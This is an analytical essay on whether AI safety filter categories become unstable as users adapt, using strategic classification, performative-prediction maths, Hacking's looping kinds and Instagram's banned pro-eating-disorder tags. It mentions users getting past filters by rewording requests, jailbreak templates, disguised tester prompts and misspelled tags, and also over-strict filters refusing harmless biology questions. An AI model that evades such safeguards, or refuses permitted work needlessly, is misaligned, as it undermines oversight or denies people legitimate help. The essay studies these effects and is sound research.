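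How much someone loses by disguising a message matters more than the exact threshold. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removes a malware link to get past a filter also removes the reason for sending the message. But a burglar loses nothing by adding "it's my own shed" to a request. In the model, everyone who would gain from adding that sentence does so, and it no longer helps the filter identify burglars.

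### The honest user just over the line

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 also affects a locked-out owner whose question scores 0.6, because she now has to reword it to get an answer. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure this as social burden, the average effort that people who deserve to be accepted must make to be accepted. If three honest owners ask questions that score 0.4, 0.55 and 0.65, the burden at a threshold of 0.7 is zero. At 0.5, the first owner still changes nothing, but the other two have to lower their scores by just over 0.05 and just over 0.15, so the average across all three is about 0.07.

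Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever looking more deserving takes more effort or money. They start from the rule that would be most accurate if nobody adapted. Once people do adapt, any rule more accurate than this one also imposes a higher burden. The rule that is most accurate after people adapt is therefore the harshest one an institution has reason to consider. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing the burden against accuracy and choosing a rule between these two.

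They also suggest tightening a rule gradually when people are still learning how to get round it. Their example is a group of romance authors who used private chats to share tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Jailbreak templates seem to spread in a similar way, so a filter strict enough to stop expert attackers may be needlessly strict in its first week.

The burden can also fall more heavily on some groups. Milli and colleagues looked at 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A lender that raises its minimum score to guard against gaming therefore widens the gap between what reliable borrowers in the two groups must do to qualify. The size of the gap is hypothetical, because the researchers assumed how hard it is to raise a score by a point. The gap also widens if two groups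 have equal scores but one finds it harder to improve them. Similarly, a stricter chatbot filter could require more effort from an honest beginner writing in a second language, who may struggle to restate a question, than from a practised jailbreaker who already has a template.

All of this assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Milli and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and the chat logs support their view. Many users sent a refused prompt again unchanged, which would be pointless if the same input always got the same verdict, as the model assumes.

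### Studying or copying the homework

In the book example, every reaction to the rule is wasted effort from the school's point of view. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider rules that people can satisfy by improving or by gaming. In their example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, or cheat on the test, or copy the homework from the internet. The teacher sees only the marks and chooses how much weight to give each.

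Suppose a student can gain 3 points on the test from an hour of cheating, 3 on the homework from an hour of copying, or 2 on each from an hour of studying. Cheating is the fastest way to raise the test mark, and copying is the fastest way to raise the homework mark. But to match the gains from an hour of studying, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes total. If the teacher weights the two marks equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points, while an hour of cheating or copying earns 3.

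If studying adds only 1 point to each mark, 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying replace the hour and leave 20 minutes to spare. No choice of weights can then persuade a student who cares only about the grade to study. In general, some choice of weights works if

(study's effect on test ÷ cheating's effect on test) + (study's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect on homework) ≥ 1.

The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any grading scheme in which better marks never hurt can induce a given division of effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

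This suggests a way to judge Anthropic's conditions for verified access to its cybersecurity models. A firm could fake its certificates or its client reference separately, but becoming good at testing helps with both, so the two conditions can reinforce each other. This is harder to achieve with a rule based on the wording of a chat request, because a burglar can't become the owner of the shed and can only benefit from the rule by sounding like the owner.

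Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people understand how their effort affects the result. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops this assumption and studies rules that accept or reject people instead of scoring them. This setting is closer to that of a chatbot user or a rejected applicant, who often has to guess what went wrong.

### Retraining on the data a rule produces

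These models are hard to apply directly because a developer rarely knows what each user gains from an answer or how much effort rewording a question takes. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, performative prediction differs from them mainly by making an assumption about how smoothly people's behaviour changes, instead of modelling their goals.

The framework comes from *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that a customer may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. θ stands for the settings of a rule, and *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases that appear once the rule is in use. The distribution map is the function that takes each θ to its *D*(θ). For a safety filter, θ could be the threshold and *D*(θ) the requests that people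 send under that threshold.

Let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the loss, or how badly the rule θ does on a case *z*. Repeated retraining means choosing the rule that would have done best on the latest data, using it, collecting new data and choosing again:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from *D*(θₜ).

A rule is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same rule, meaning that it is still the best fit to data that include people's reactions to it. The developer then has no reason, based on those data, to revise it.

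Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

Each symbol measures how strongly one thing responds to another:

- ε is the sensitivity of people's behaviour to the rule. If the developer changes θ by one unit, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of earth.
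- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when either the data or the rule changes.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best rule, so the data pin that rule down firmly.

The condition comes from following one change through a round of retraining. If the rule moves by 1, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ and moves the best rule by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each revision is smaller than the one before, and the revisions shrink towards zero.

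The condition can't be relaxed in general. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle when ε is at least γ/β, or when the loss has no minimum curvature. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the rule predicts at least ½, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0, and no stable rule exists.

### One filter, two reactions

An invented filter makes the theorem easier to follow. It refuses requests that score above θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. At each revision, the developer sets the new θ to the average score of the harmful requests that arrived under the old one. When θ falls, people who send harmful requests word them more mildly, so the average falls too. Suppose that it is

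0.3 + 0.5θ.

If the first threshold is 0.9, the average harmful request scores 0.75, and that becomes the next threshold. People react again, and the average drops to 0.675. Now suppose instead that people react more strongly, so that the average is

−0.2 + 1.2θ.

| Revision | Threshold, milder reaction | Threshold, stronger reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.856 |
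| 3 | 0.6375 | 0.827 |
| 6 | 0.605 | 0.701 |
| 12 | 0.600 | 0.108 |

With the milder reaction, the threshold settles at 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its distance from 0.6 halves with each revision. With the stronger reaction, the steps start small but grow by 20% each time. At the 13th revision, the threshold reaches zero and the filter refuses almost everything. A developer who saw only the first three revisions might think the second filter was more stable.

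An average is the number that minimises squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so the theorem's condition becomes ε < 1. If all harmful scores shift together, ε is 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

The developer can estimate ε from three successive thresholds. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that, for rules of this form, ε is the ratio of one change in the threshold to the change before it. The ratio is −0.075/−0.15 = 0.5 for the first filter and −0.024/−0.02 = 1.2 for the second. The estimate is valid only if nothing else changes between revisions. Developers often release a new model or rewrite a policy in that time, as the earlier cases show, so few real series would qualify.

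No sensible developer would follow the second column to the end. Anthropic, for example, chose thresholds for its weapons filters within fixed limits on false alarms. If such a limit stopped the invented threshold at 0.8, harmful requests would average −0.2 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the average one would get through. The threshold would look steady from outside, but the developer would have to replace this unstable criterion with another way to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, for instance by training a filter on different features or judging the answers instead.

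### Strong reactions and fresh data

Perdomo's theorem gives no reassurance when people react strongly. Hardt argues that retraining can still converge if part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model. He gives the example of a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video. People watch what the site displays prominently, but they also respond to the quality of the video, which he calls a stable signal. In a simple version, the next prediction is

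(stable signal + *b* × current prediction) / (1 + δ),

where *b* is the strength of the feedback and δ is a penalty on large predictions, which the developer chooses. Without the penalty, predictions converge only if *b* is between −1 and 1. With it, they converge if *b* is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough δ can tame any fixed amount of feedback. The penalty distorts the size of the predictions but preserves the ranking of the videos by quality.

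For the second filter, the equivalent would be a penalty for moving the threshold away from 0.9. If this penalty counts half as much as the squared error, the threshold settles at about 0.83. Harmful requests then average 0.80, so the average harmful request is not blocked. The penalty stops the revisions, but a developer who used it would have to check that the filter still worked.

Hardt also applies the idea to language models trained on text that earlier models wrote. Suppose each round of training uses a share λ of text from the latest model, and the rest is fresh text from a fixed, good source. In an idealised setting with unlimited data, the model's distance from the source shrinks by a factor of λ each round. If 90% of the text is machine-written, the distance after 20 rounds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its starting value. Convergence is slower if the developer also keeps all the older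 machine-written text. If λ is 1, the model never gets closer to the source.

This matters for safety training because developers now use models to write training examples and grade the results. Regular samples of real requests could keep this process from drifting towards what models generate and away from what users ask. But Hardt's source stays the same from round to round, while real users may change their requests in response to the filter. Fresh data would then bring the filter closer to current behaviour, but the filter might never settle.

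### A stable rule can be a poor one

The first filter settles at 0.6, where harmful requests also average 0.6. If their scores are spread evenly around that average, half of them get through. Retraining made the filter track an average, as the developer specified, but few people would consider it a good filter.

A stable rule may not be the best by the developer's own measure. Perdomo and colleagues call a rule performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after people have reacted to it. Their example is a biased coin whose bias grows with the strength of the prediction. The stable setting is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the part of the bias that would exist anyway and ε is the effect of the prediction. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are about 0.22 and 0.25. The stronger prediction does better because it makes the coin easier to predict. Retraining misses this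 advantage because it fits the latest data without accounting for how the new rule will change the data.

The two settings are close when people react weakly, since they are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. In strategic classification, Jury would find the optimal rule by anticipating Contestant's response, as in the move from 0.7 to 0.5, whereas repeated retraining only adjusts to what people have already done.

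Both kinds of model also leave out changes in what counts as harmful. Hardt and colleagues attach the true label to the original input and keep it fixed during the game. Perdomo and colleagues allow outcomes to respond to the rule, as in the bank example, but they assume that the same rule always produces the same distribution. A court ruling, a more capable model or a new view of what teenagers may discuss would break that assumption. The models can therefore describe how a criterion is revised as people respond to it, but not how people come to redefine the category itself.

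### Banned tags on Instagram

In February 2012, a widely read article in the Huffington Post described blogs that promoted eating disorders. By May, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had announced plans to reduce such content. Instagram blocked searches for some of the tags people used on these posts and put warnings on others. In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) used about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to study what happened next.

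Users kept posting under altered spellings of the moderated tags. Chancellor and colleagues followed 17 of these tags and found hundreds of variants, about 40 per tag on average, which became more complex over time. Posts with the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community did, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's account of the study.

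The university's headline adds that banning words "makes it worse", which is harder to establish. The most committed members may have been the first to adopt the new spellings, and their posts would probably have been more extreme and more popular within the group anyway. The researchers had no similar community without a ban to compare with. They do suggest, plausibly, that searches now brought up many similar tags that weren't blocked, so people found more of this content than before.

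This is better evidence for the first two links of the three-link test than most of the AI cases provide. It covers ordinary users over several years, and the change went in a common direction. The evidence for the third link is weaker, because the study follows users' reactions to the moderation, not a series of revisions Instagram made in response. Press attention also preceded the first bans, which shows that a company may act for reasons unrelated to how users adapt.

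Strategic classification explains why the variants appeared, since changing one letter takes little effort and is enough to avoid a list of exact words. *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) found that, in more than two million posts, altered spellings became more frequent and moved further from the originals. Users who wanted only to avoid the list would be expected to stop at the easiest spelling that worked. Newcomers instead adopted the most extreme spellings, and those who did so tended to stay active for longer.

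Evasion may be part of the reason, if users expected Instagram to block the milder variants next. But Stewart and colleagues also treat unusual spelling as a way for a community to build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. A spelling that began as a way around the rule could then have become a sign of membership. That would be closer to Hacking's interest in how people understand themselves than to a strategic calculation. The reaction would also be harder to reverse, because people who value the spelling might keep it even if Instagram lifted the ban.

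Coded language of this kind probably matters less for chatbots. People who use a tag have to agree on its spelling so that others can find it, which also lets anyone who studies the community collect the variants. A person talking to a chatbot needs only the model to understand, so they can use a disguise that nobody else has seen. However, a modern filter scores a message's meaning as well as its spelling, so changing one letter should achieve much less than it did on Instagram in 2012.

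Chancellor suggested letting people search for the tags but showing them links to support organisations first, or adding recovery-related terms to the search suggestions. Either way, users would have less reason to invent new spellings, because the old ones would still work.

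## Whether feedback makes safety categories inherently unstable

Instagram's users had several years to work around its banned tags. Most AI safety categories haven't existed that long, and the evidence about how people react to them is more scattered. The table compares the six AI cases. A gap in the last column may only mean that nobody has published the figures.

| Case | Who responds | What they change | What the developer revised | Stated cause | Links shown |
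|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in public chat logs | Users | Some leave, resend the prompt or try a jailbreak | No revision traced | None | People respond |
| OpenAI's move to safe completion | Users who disguise a purpose, according to OpenAI | Wording of requests (not measured) | Training reward and written rule on illicit behaviour | Disguised intent, dual-use questions, more capable models | A revision, only partly tied to users |
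| Self-harm rules | One teenager (alleged), families, clinicians | Framing of requests as fiction | Rules for teenagers, new categories, use of earlier chats | Expert advice, safety of minors, recent crises | People respond (weak evidence) |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Paid testers, ordinary users of Fable 5 | Testers disguise prompts, users complain | Filter design, later the rules on biology | Weaknesses found by testers, cost, needless refusals | All three, among testers only |
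| Cybersecurity | Security workers, researchers who got round a filter | Applications and account security, attack prompts | Access tiers, one new filter | More capable models, friction for defenders, the reported bypass | People respond; the bypass resembles a small loop |
| Shared hazard lists | Developers | Possibly their training, to suit the tests | Hazard definitions, test prompts, secrecy | Coverage, overlaps between categories, new attacks | None clearly |

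Unlike in Hacking's examples, the ordinary users who influenced a rule in these cases mostly did so by complaining, and their requests stayed the same. Khalidi (2009), in *Interactive Kinds*, counts this kind of influence as interaction. He imagines campaigners who get child prostitution recognised as a form of child abuse, so that experts have to rethink what an abuser is, even though the campaigners are not the people the concept classifies. His account describes the caterpillar screenshots well, although they complete no loop under the three-link test.

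The cases differ most in what the category applies to. A refused question about locks is over in a minute, whereas a verified defender keeps that status for months. They also differ in how much external facts limit the developer's choices. Chemistry limits what Anthropic can sensibly count as a nerve agent, but OpenAI has no comparable constraint when it decides where emotional reliance begins.

### The four steps, applied

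As Tsou reconstructs it, Hacking's argument is that people who become aware of how they are classified change their behaviour, which forces the classification to be revised and so makes it inherently unstable.

Those classified in these cases often know it, but a user may never learn that her messages were flagged or that her account was labeled higher-risk.

The claim about behaviour also holds, but only for a minority of users, who often react without changing the text of their prompts. Kireyev matched 739 pairs of similar prompts from GPT-3.5-turbo conversations in which the model had refused one prompt and answered the other. In 455 of these pairs, the two prompts were nearly identical. In some of those, one person had pasted the same jailbreak again. These users have reacted to the rule, but their prompts contain no new text for a filter to detect.

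The argument fails at the claim that experts must revise their classifications. Hacking needs this claim to hold for human classifications in general, because his conclusion covers all or nearly all of them. Tsou thinks it holds only for some. The six cases fit Tsou's view, because they contain only one full loop, a small one among Anthropic's paid testers, and something close to a second, in the repair of Fable's filter after researchers got around it.

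A defender of Hacking could answer that companies publish very little, so loops may be common but undocumented. That is a fair reason to leave several of the cases open, but not to assume that they contain loops. A better defence is that Hacking's claim was once narrower. As Tsou acknowledges, Hacking's 1995 paper on looping concerned classifications specific to a time and place, such as multiple personality, and left out ones that apply everywhere, such as body mass. Emotional reliance on a chatbot is certainly specific to its time, so if Hacking's argument works for any safety category, it should work for that one. However, OpenAI defined the category only in October 2025 and has not published a revision that it attributes to users' reactions.

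The argument's conclusion could still be true for other reasons. OpenAI's self-harm rules were unstable by any ordinary standard, but OpenAI attributed the changes to causes other than users' reactions to the rules. Hacking thought the instability came from how classified people react, so a category that changes because its surroundings change is not *inherently* unstable in his sense.

### Is there a virus underneath?

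Tsou's main counterexamples are medical. An HIV diagnosis can change how a person lives, through stress or stigma for example, but doctors don't have to redefine HIV, because the word refers to a virus that stigma doesn't affect. Similarly, phenylketonuria is an inherited lack of an enzyme, and infants who have it benefit from avoiding phenylalanine in their diet whatever anyone thinks of the diagnosis. Tsou calls these biological kinds. Their members share a cluster of properties held together by a mechanism that is at least partly inside the members themselves. This is why doctors can use what they learn from one patient to predict how the next will respond.

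Safety categories are constructed, but a few are based on physical facts, such as the toxicity of a nerve agent. Developers can rely on these facts because they stay the same whatever pretext a user gives.

The comparison with HIV does not hold for detection. Users can reword a request to get past a filter on incoming messages, but a blood test looks for signs of the virus, which do not depend on how the patient describes the illness. The forbidden subject can therefore stay the same while the developer keeps changing how it is detected, as Anthropic did when it redesigned its filters. A filter on the model's answers is closer to the blood test, because usable instructions have to contain the dangerous content in some form.

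Tsou places some classifications, including depression, between the natural and the social. A large international study found a common core of signs everywhere, including sadness, anxiety and lack of energy. But patients in China more typically report headaches and dizziness, while patients in the West more typically report guilt. Tsou suggests using uniformity across cultures as a rough measure of how far biology determines a condition, and treating the local variants as subtypes that looping may have produced.

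A similar test could work for safety categories, comparing developers instead of cultures. If companies in different countries independently draw a boundary in the same place, something outside the companies probably keeps it there. Judging by the shared lists, developers agree well on the names of categories but much less on their contents. Agreement can also come from copying, as when Meta adopted the MLCommons taxonomy, or from a shared law or treaty, so the test would be informative only for lists written separately.

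Tsou places groups such as policemen and widows at the conventional end. Their members share a social position but need not have anything biological in common. The verified defender also belongs there, since OpenAI and Anthropic created the status and changing its conditions changes who has it. No underlying trait makes the category hard to revise, but a conventional category can last a long time if nobody has a reason to change it.

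### Change that nobody foresaw

Laimann thinks that change causes trouble for science when existing theory did not lead anyone to expect it, and that Hacking and his critics both misidentify the problem. Water boils at a lower temperature when the air pressure falls, but physicists don't call water unstable, because their theory already covers this.

Laimann also doesn't think speed is the issue. The philosopher Ron Mallon had suggested that knowledge of a changing kind is possible as long as theories improve faster than its members change. Laimann points out that within 30 hours, one cell of some bacterial strains can grow into a population in which every position in the genome has mutated 30 times, and no theory improves at that rate. Biologists can still study bacteria because they understand mutation and selection, can borrow results from species that change more slowly, such as fruit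 flies, and can isolate a strain in a dish. This weakens the argument that AI developers avoid Hacking's problem because they can change a threshold in minutes. A developer who doesn't understand why the requests have changed can revise the threshold quickly and still get it wrong every time.

Laimann traces the unpredictability to the way many human classifications combine a *base kind*, defined by the properties that make someone a member, with a *status kind*, the social position people occupy once others recognise them as members. People acquire the status even if others only *believe* that they belong to the base kind. Unemployed people, for example, lack paid work and are available for it, but they also carry a stigma. Researchers who attributed their poor health to money worries and lack of routine were slow to study the stigma, a mistake Laimann calls biased conceptualisation.

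An account that OpenAI treats as higher risk has both a base and a status. The base is a set of features in the user's conversations. The status is what follows from the label, such as stricter limits, and an honest programmer whose account is labeled gets it just as an attacker does. Suppose she then starts every request with two paragraphs about her job and her good intentions. A developer who studied only the text might read the preamble as a sign of manipulation, when she wrote it because the developer had labeled her account higher risk.

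Feedback that stabilises a category is even harder to notice, because there is no visible misfit as there is when people outgrow a classification. Laimann's example of stabilising feedback is the history of ideas about men and women. Societies brought up boys and girls according to supposed natural differences, the children grew into them, and scientists took the result as confirmation. Vetted access could mislead a developer in the same way. Moving verified professionals out of the ordinary group raises the share of attackers among those who remain, which seems to justify the developer's suspicion of that group even though the scheme helped to cause the increase.

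The argument has less force for requests that attach no lasting status to anyone. Developers can also foresee quite a lot. They don't need a deep theory of social status to predict that users who can get an answer by adding five words will often add them. But they could hardly have predicted which template would circulate, or that caterpillars would become the emblem of an over-cautious biology filter. Laimann makes a similar point about the Stonewall riots of 1969, which changed the social position of gay people in a way that historians can discuss but could not have forecast. She says researchers should be cautious until they understand the status as well as the base, but she doesn't claim that such kinds can never support predictions.

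### Dogs, and people who pretend

If loops need people who understand how others have classified them, AI categories should loop only through their human users. Khalidi denies that awareness is needed, and his best example is the dog. Some 15,000 years ago, people began to treat certain wolves as tamer than others and, knowingly or not, to breed from them. The descendants became tamer still, and people had to introduce new classifications for them, first the domestic dog and later the separate breeds. The wolves did not need to know how people classified them for this loop to occur.

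Hacking replied that such feedback works over many generations and not on individuals. Khalidi points out that trainers also shape individual dogs, and he sees no reason why the slower process should matter less, since it changes the animals more thoroughly. Tsou adds that after governments made marijuana illegal, growers moved indoors and bred much stronger plants, and botanists now disagree about whether to recognise one species of cannabis or several.

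On this view, the account covers a program that mutates prompts until one gets through, without any special argument about the person who started it. Benchmarks are a closer parallel to the dogs. When developers repeatedly keep the versions of a model that do well on a safety test, they are doing something like selective breeding. The models don't need to be aware of the hazard list, and MLCommons may still have to write new prompts because of how the models have turned out.

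Allen (2018), in *Kinds behaving badly*, accepts that feedback is widespread but argues that the human sort is distinctive. She first defends Hacking's link between classification and intentional action against an objection by the philosopher Rachel Cooper. Cooper imagines Ug, who lived before language, banging two flints together. She argues that he can mean to make fire rather than music, or music rather than fire, even though he has no description of either. Allen agrees that Ug needs no words, but replies that he must be able to tell the two outcomes apart and prefer one, which is already a kind of classification. A new classification can therefore make new intentions possible.

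People can also be wrong about themselves, and they can pretend. Allen describes someone with autism who isn't distressed by changes to her routine but believes she must be, because autistic people are supposed to be, and so she keeps to it. Other autistic people, especially girls, hide their traits at school. Allen reports that the current American diagnostic manual now mentions this masking, which would mean that concealment led to a revision of the manual. (The girls may have been hiding their traits from classmates rather than reacting to the diagnosis, which would make this a less clear example of looping.) A tuberculosis bacillus can do neither, and its behavior doesn't change when a biologist credits it with a property it lacks.

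Both kinds of behaviour have counterparts in chats. A user who says "locksmith" because he wrongly believes the word will get him an answer is mistaken, and a burglar who claims the shed is his own is faking. Allen's argument relies on fakers usually behaving a little differently from the people they imitate, and she cites research on liars and on the strain of masking. In a single typed sentence, however, there can be no difference, since the burglar types the same words as the owner. Over a long conversation he may give himself away, for instance by not knowing what kind of lock he supposedly bought.

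Cooper's general answer to arguments of this type, which Tsou quotes with approval, is that only human kinds respond to ideas, but only bacteria respond to antibiotics, and someone would have to explain why the first fact is more fundamental. This seems right on the question of whether categories are unstable, because a loop driven by selection forces a revision just as surely as one driven by deceit. Allen's distinction matters more for what a developer should do next. A published breed standard has no effect on a dog until a breeder reads it, but publishing the conditions for an exemption can change how people behave before the developer changes the filter.

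### Reactions or fragile causes

In *Reflexivity and fragility*, Northcott (2022) goes further than Laimann and doubts that feedback deserves the attention it gets. He uses *reflexivity* for cases in which studying or theorising about something influences it, as in Hacking's loops. He calls a relation *fragile* if, in the circumstances that matter, nobody can predict when it will hold. An astronomer can predict the path of a real moon with Newton's theory, which works the same way everywhere. But if a child is carrying a toy moon round a toy planet, predicting its path requires knowing whether the child is bored, hungry or playing with a friend. No single model covers all these cases, so the investigator has to find out each time which of many rules of thumb applies.

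Northcott sorts examples by both properties to see which property determines the best method. The table gives one or two of his examples in each cell and adds a counterpart from AI safety in italics.

| | Classification influences what it classifies | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable relations | Domestic dogs; *users adding a free claim of ownership* | Newtonian gravity; *the toxicity of a nerve agent* |
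| Fragile relations | Schizophrenia, autism; *which jailbreak template spreads* | Invasive species, the truces of the First World War; *what the next model will be able to do* |

Breeders routinely predict the results of dog breeding, even though it involves feedback. Ecologists know dozens of patterns in invasions by foreign plants, which involve no feedback, but still can't say reliably which invasion will succeed. Among both stable and fragile cases, the same method works with or without feedback, so Northcott concludes that what matters is fragility.

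Most of the stated causes in the six cases support him. Models whose abilities were hard to establish even after training, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, led to the biggest changes to the cybersecurity rules. Lawsuits and embarrassing screenshots were no easier to foresee. A developer who understood users' reactions perfectly would still have had to make many of these revisions.

His advice on method also applies here. The convergence condition for repeated retraining is a wide-ranging model of the kind that works for real moons. It is right only if people's sensitivity to a rule stays the same from one revision to the next. Where that sensitivity depends on a new model, a news story or a template that happened to spread, the developer has to examine new conversations each time.

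Northcott's argument is a little circular, however, because he defines fragility as unpredictability, so fragile relations will naturally be hard to predict. Calling a relation fragile locates the difficulty without explaining it, and in some cases feedback is the explanation. He concedes much of this. In a bank run, depositors hear that a bank is in trouble and cause that trouble by withdrawing their money. Governments that understand the mechanism can prevent the run by guaranteeing deposits. MLCommons similarly hid half its prompts from developers who might train towards them. It made its scores more dependable by anticipating that particular reaction, and it could not have worked out what to hide from a general warning about fragile causes.

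### Four things that can change

Some of this disagreement arises because "the category is unstable" can mean several things. Laimann separates changes in a kind's members from changes in what experts believe about the kind, and she recommends not speaking of "kinds changing" at all, since the phrase covers both. For safety categories, it helps to separate four meanings.

| What changes | Example | What stayed the same |
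|---|---|---|
| The requests | Anthropic's testers disguised their questions | The list of forbidden substances |
| The set of cases covered | "What is protein?" stopped triggering a fallback | The wording of the question |
| The criterion | OpenAI replaced a test of what the prompt sought with one of "meaningful facilitation" | The aim of not helping with crime |
| The purpose | MLCommons' concern about elections went from misinformation to advice without a disclaimer | The subject of the questions |

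A category's definition, the criterion used to apply it, and the cases it covers can change separately. Khalidi describes people who reject the label of child abuser and change their behaviour until it no longer applies. The class then shrinks although its definition stays the same. An engineer can also replace a filter with a cheaper one that classifies nearly all cases the same way, which changes the criterion in use but hardly affects which cases are covered. Anthropic was aiming for roughly this when it cut the running cost of its filters.

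It is debatable whether the purpose changed in the elections example. MLCommons may see the disclaimer as a practical substitute for checking facts, in which case only the criterion changed. But the new rule is so far from the original worry that it is at least reasonable to say the purpose changed.

Users' reactions have the clearest effect on requests and a weaker, less consistent effect on criteria. None of the six cases shows users' adaptation changing the harm that a developer wanted to prevent. In Hacking's account of schizophrenia, by contrast, patients changed what it was to have the condition as well as the list of symptoms. The term "moving target" suggests this deeper kind of change.

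### Whether the name still refers to the same thing

Suppose a developer reports fewer unsafe answers about illicit behaviour this year than last, but between the two reports it changed its rule to allow general accounts of how car thieves operate. The two figures may not measure the same thing, even though they have the same name.

Philosophers meet this problem in *conceptual engineering*, the project of improving the concepts people use. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) discuss a worry that the philosopher Herman Cappelen named Strawson's Challenge. The worry is that people who revise a term don't answer the old questions better but, in Cappelen's words, "simply change the topic". In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Haslanger (2020) notes that some philosophers consider the project impossible, or possible only in a very restricted sense, while others embrace it. She finds the debate confusing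 because participants start from such different accounts.

In earlier work, which Allen summarises, Haslanger distinguishes three kinds of concept. The *manifest* concept is the one people think they are applying, the *operative* concept is the one they actually apply, and the *target* concept is the one it would be correct to apply. A developer's written policy is roughly its manifest concept, and the trained filter is its operative one. The target, if there is one, is presumably the harm. The three can differ, as they did when a weapons filter blocked caterpillars.

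The view that a criterion alone settles what a category's name refers to leaves too little room for error and none for looping effects. On this view, "illicit behaviour" means whatever OpenAI's current rule covers, so in August 2025 OpenAI replaced the category with a new one under the same name, and nobody should compare figures from before and after. That strictness about statistics is admirable. But if the filter is the criterion, the question about caterpillars was a forbidden biology question for as long as Fable's filter blocked it, and Anthropic had no error to correct. If the criterion is instead the written rule, a filter can misapply it, but the rule itself can never fail to capture what it was meant to cover. Looping effects are impossible in either case, because a loop needs one classification that survives its own revision.

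The harm to be prevented is a better anchor for some categories. Tsou explains that Hacking tried a similar approach for autism, borrowing Hilary Putnam's idea that a word has both a referent and a *stereotype*, the beliefs and typical examples that people associate with it. If autism is some underlying pathology, the word can go on referring to that pathology while the stereotype changes with the patients. Applied to chemical weapons, this gives the natural result that Anthropic's old and new filters were two attempts to recognise the same danger, and the new one can be better at it. Haslanger and other philosophers, usually called functionalists, take a similar approach. They judge a revised concept by whether it still serves the purpose people needed the old one for. By that standard, MLCommons may well have changed the subject on elections.

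But a harm may not have a definite boundary for its name to mark. Friedrich Waismann called this feature of language *open texture*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* discusses his example of a creature that seems to be a cat but turns out to have extraordinary properties. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't determine whether the creature is a strange cat or a new species, so the question is open until someone settles it. "Significant help with a biological weapon" is open in the same way. Past decisions about textbooks and search engines don't determine how much a capable model can explain about virology before its help becomes significant.

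According to *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Waismann did not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The difference matters to developers. Whether the shed belongs to the person asking is a fact the system doesn't know, and better evidence would settle it. How much virology is too much may have no answer yet, in which case more data will not settle it by itself and the developer has to make a decision.

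That suggests a third view, on which the developer's decision keeps a category's reference fixed. An amended statute remains the same statute because the legislature says so, and a developer might likewise declare that a revised category continues the old one. This view is clearly right for the verified defender category. When Anthropic divided its programme into three tiers in October 2026, it remained the same programme because Anthropic ran it as one, and no independent fact about defenders could have made the new scheme cover a different subject from the old.

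In other cases, letting a company decide whether a category has stayed the same seems too easy, because it could call any change a continuation and often has a motive to do so. Anthropic made such a claim of continuity when it described the August change to Fable's biology filter as a reduction in false positives. Other people also use these category names, so one organisation can't settle their meaning for everyone. Meta kept elections as a separate category after MLCommons had merged it into another, and neither decision could settle what "the MLCommons hazards" meant for everyone else.

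Cappelen's answer to Strawson's Challenge might provide a way to check a developer's claim that a revised category continues the old one. He accepts that a revision changes what a word means, but holds that speakers can still be on the same *topic*, which is broader than any exact meaning. The developer's claim would then need some support from how other people talk. The topic is the same if regulators and users who discuss last year's rule and this year's naturally take themselves to be discussing one subject.

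Critics question Cappelen's reliance on continuity of topic. Sawyer, in *The role of concepts in fixing language*, argues that this continuity itself needs explaining, and that only concepts, which Cappelen leaves out of his theory, can explain it. Huetter-Almerigi (2022), in *Do you value topic-continuity*, argues that Cappelen's insistence on continuity has moral and strategic motives. Such motives are a reason to ask for evidence of continuity that doesn't depend on the category's name, even though a developer may be right that its category has survived a revision. The developer could apply the old and new criteria to the same sample of requests and publish the cases where the results differ.
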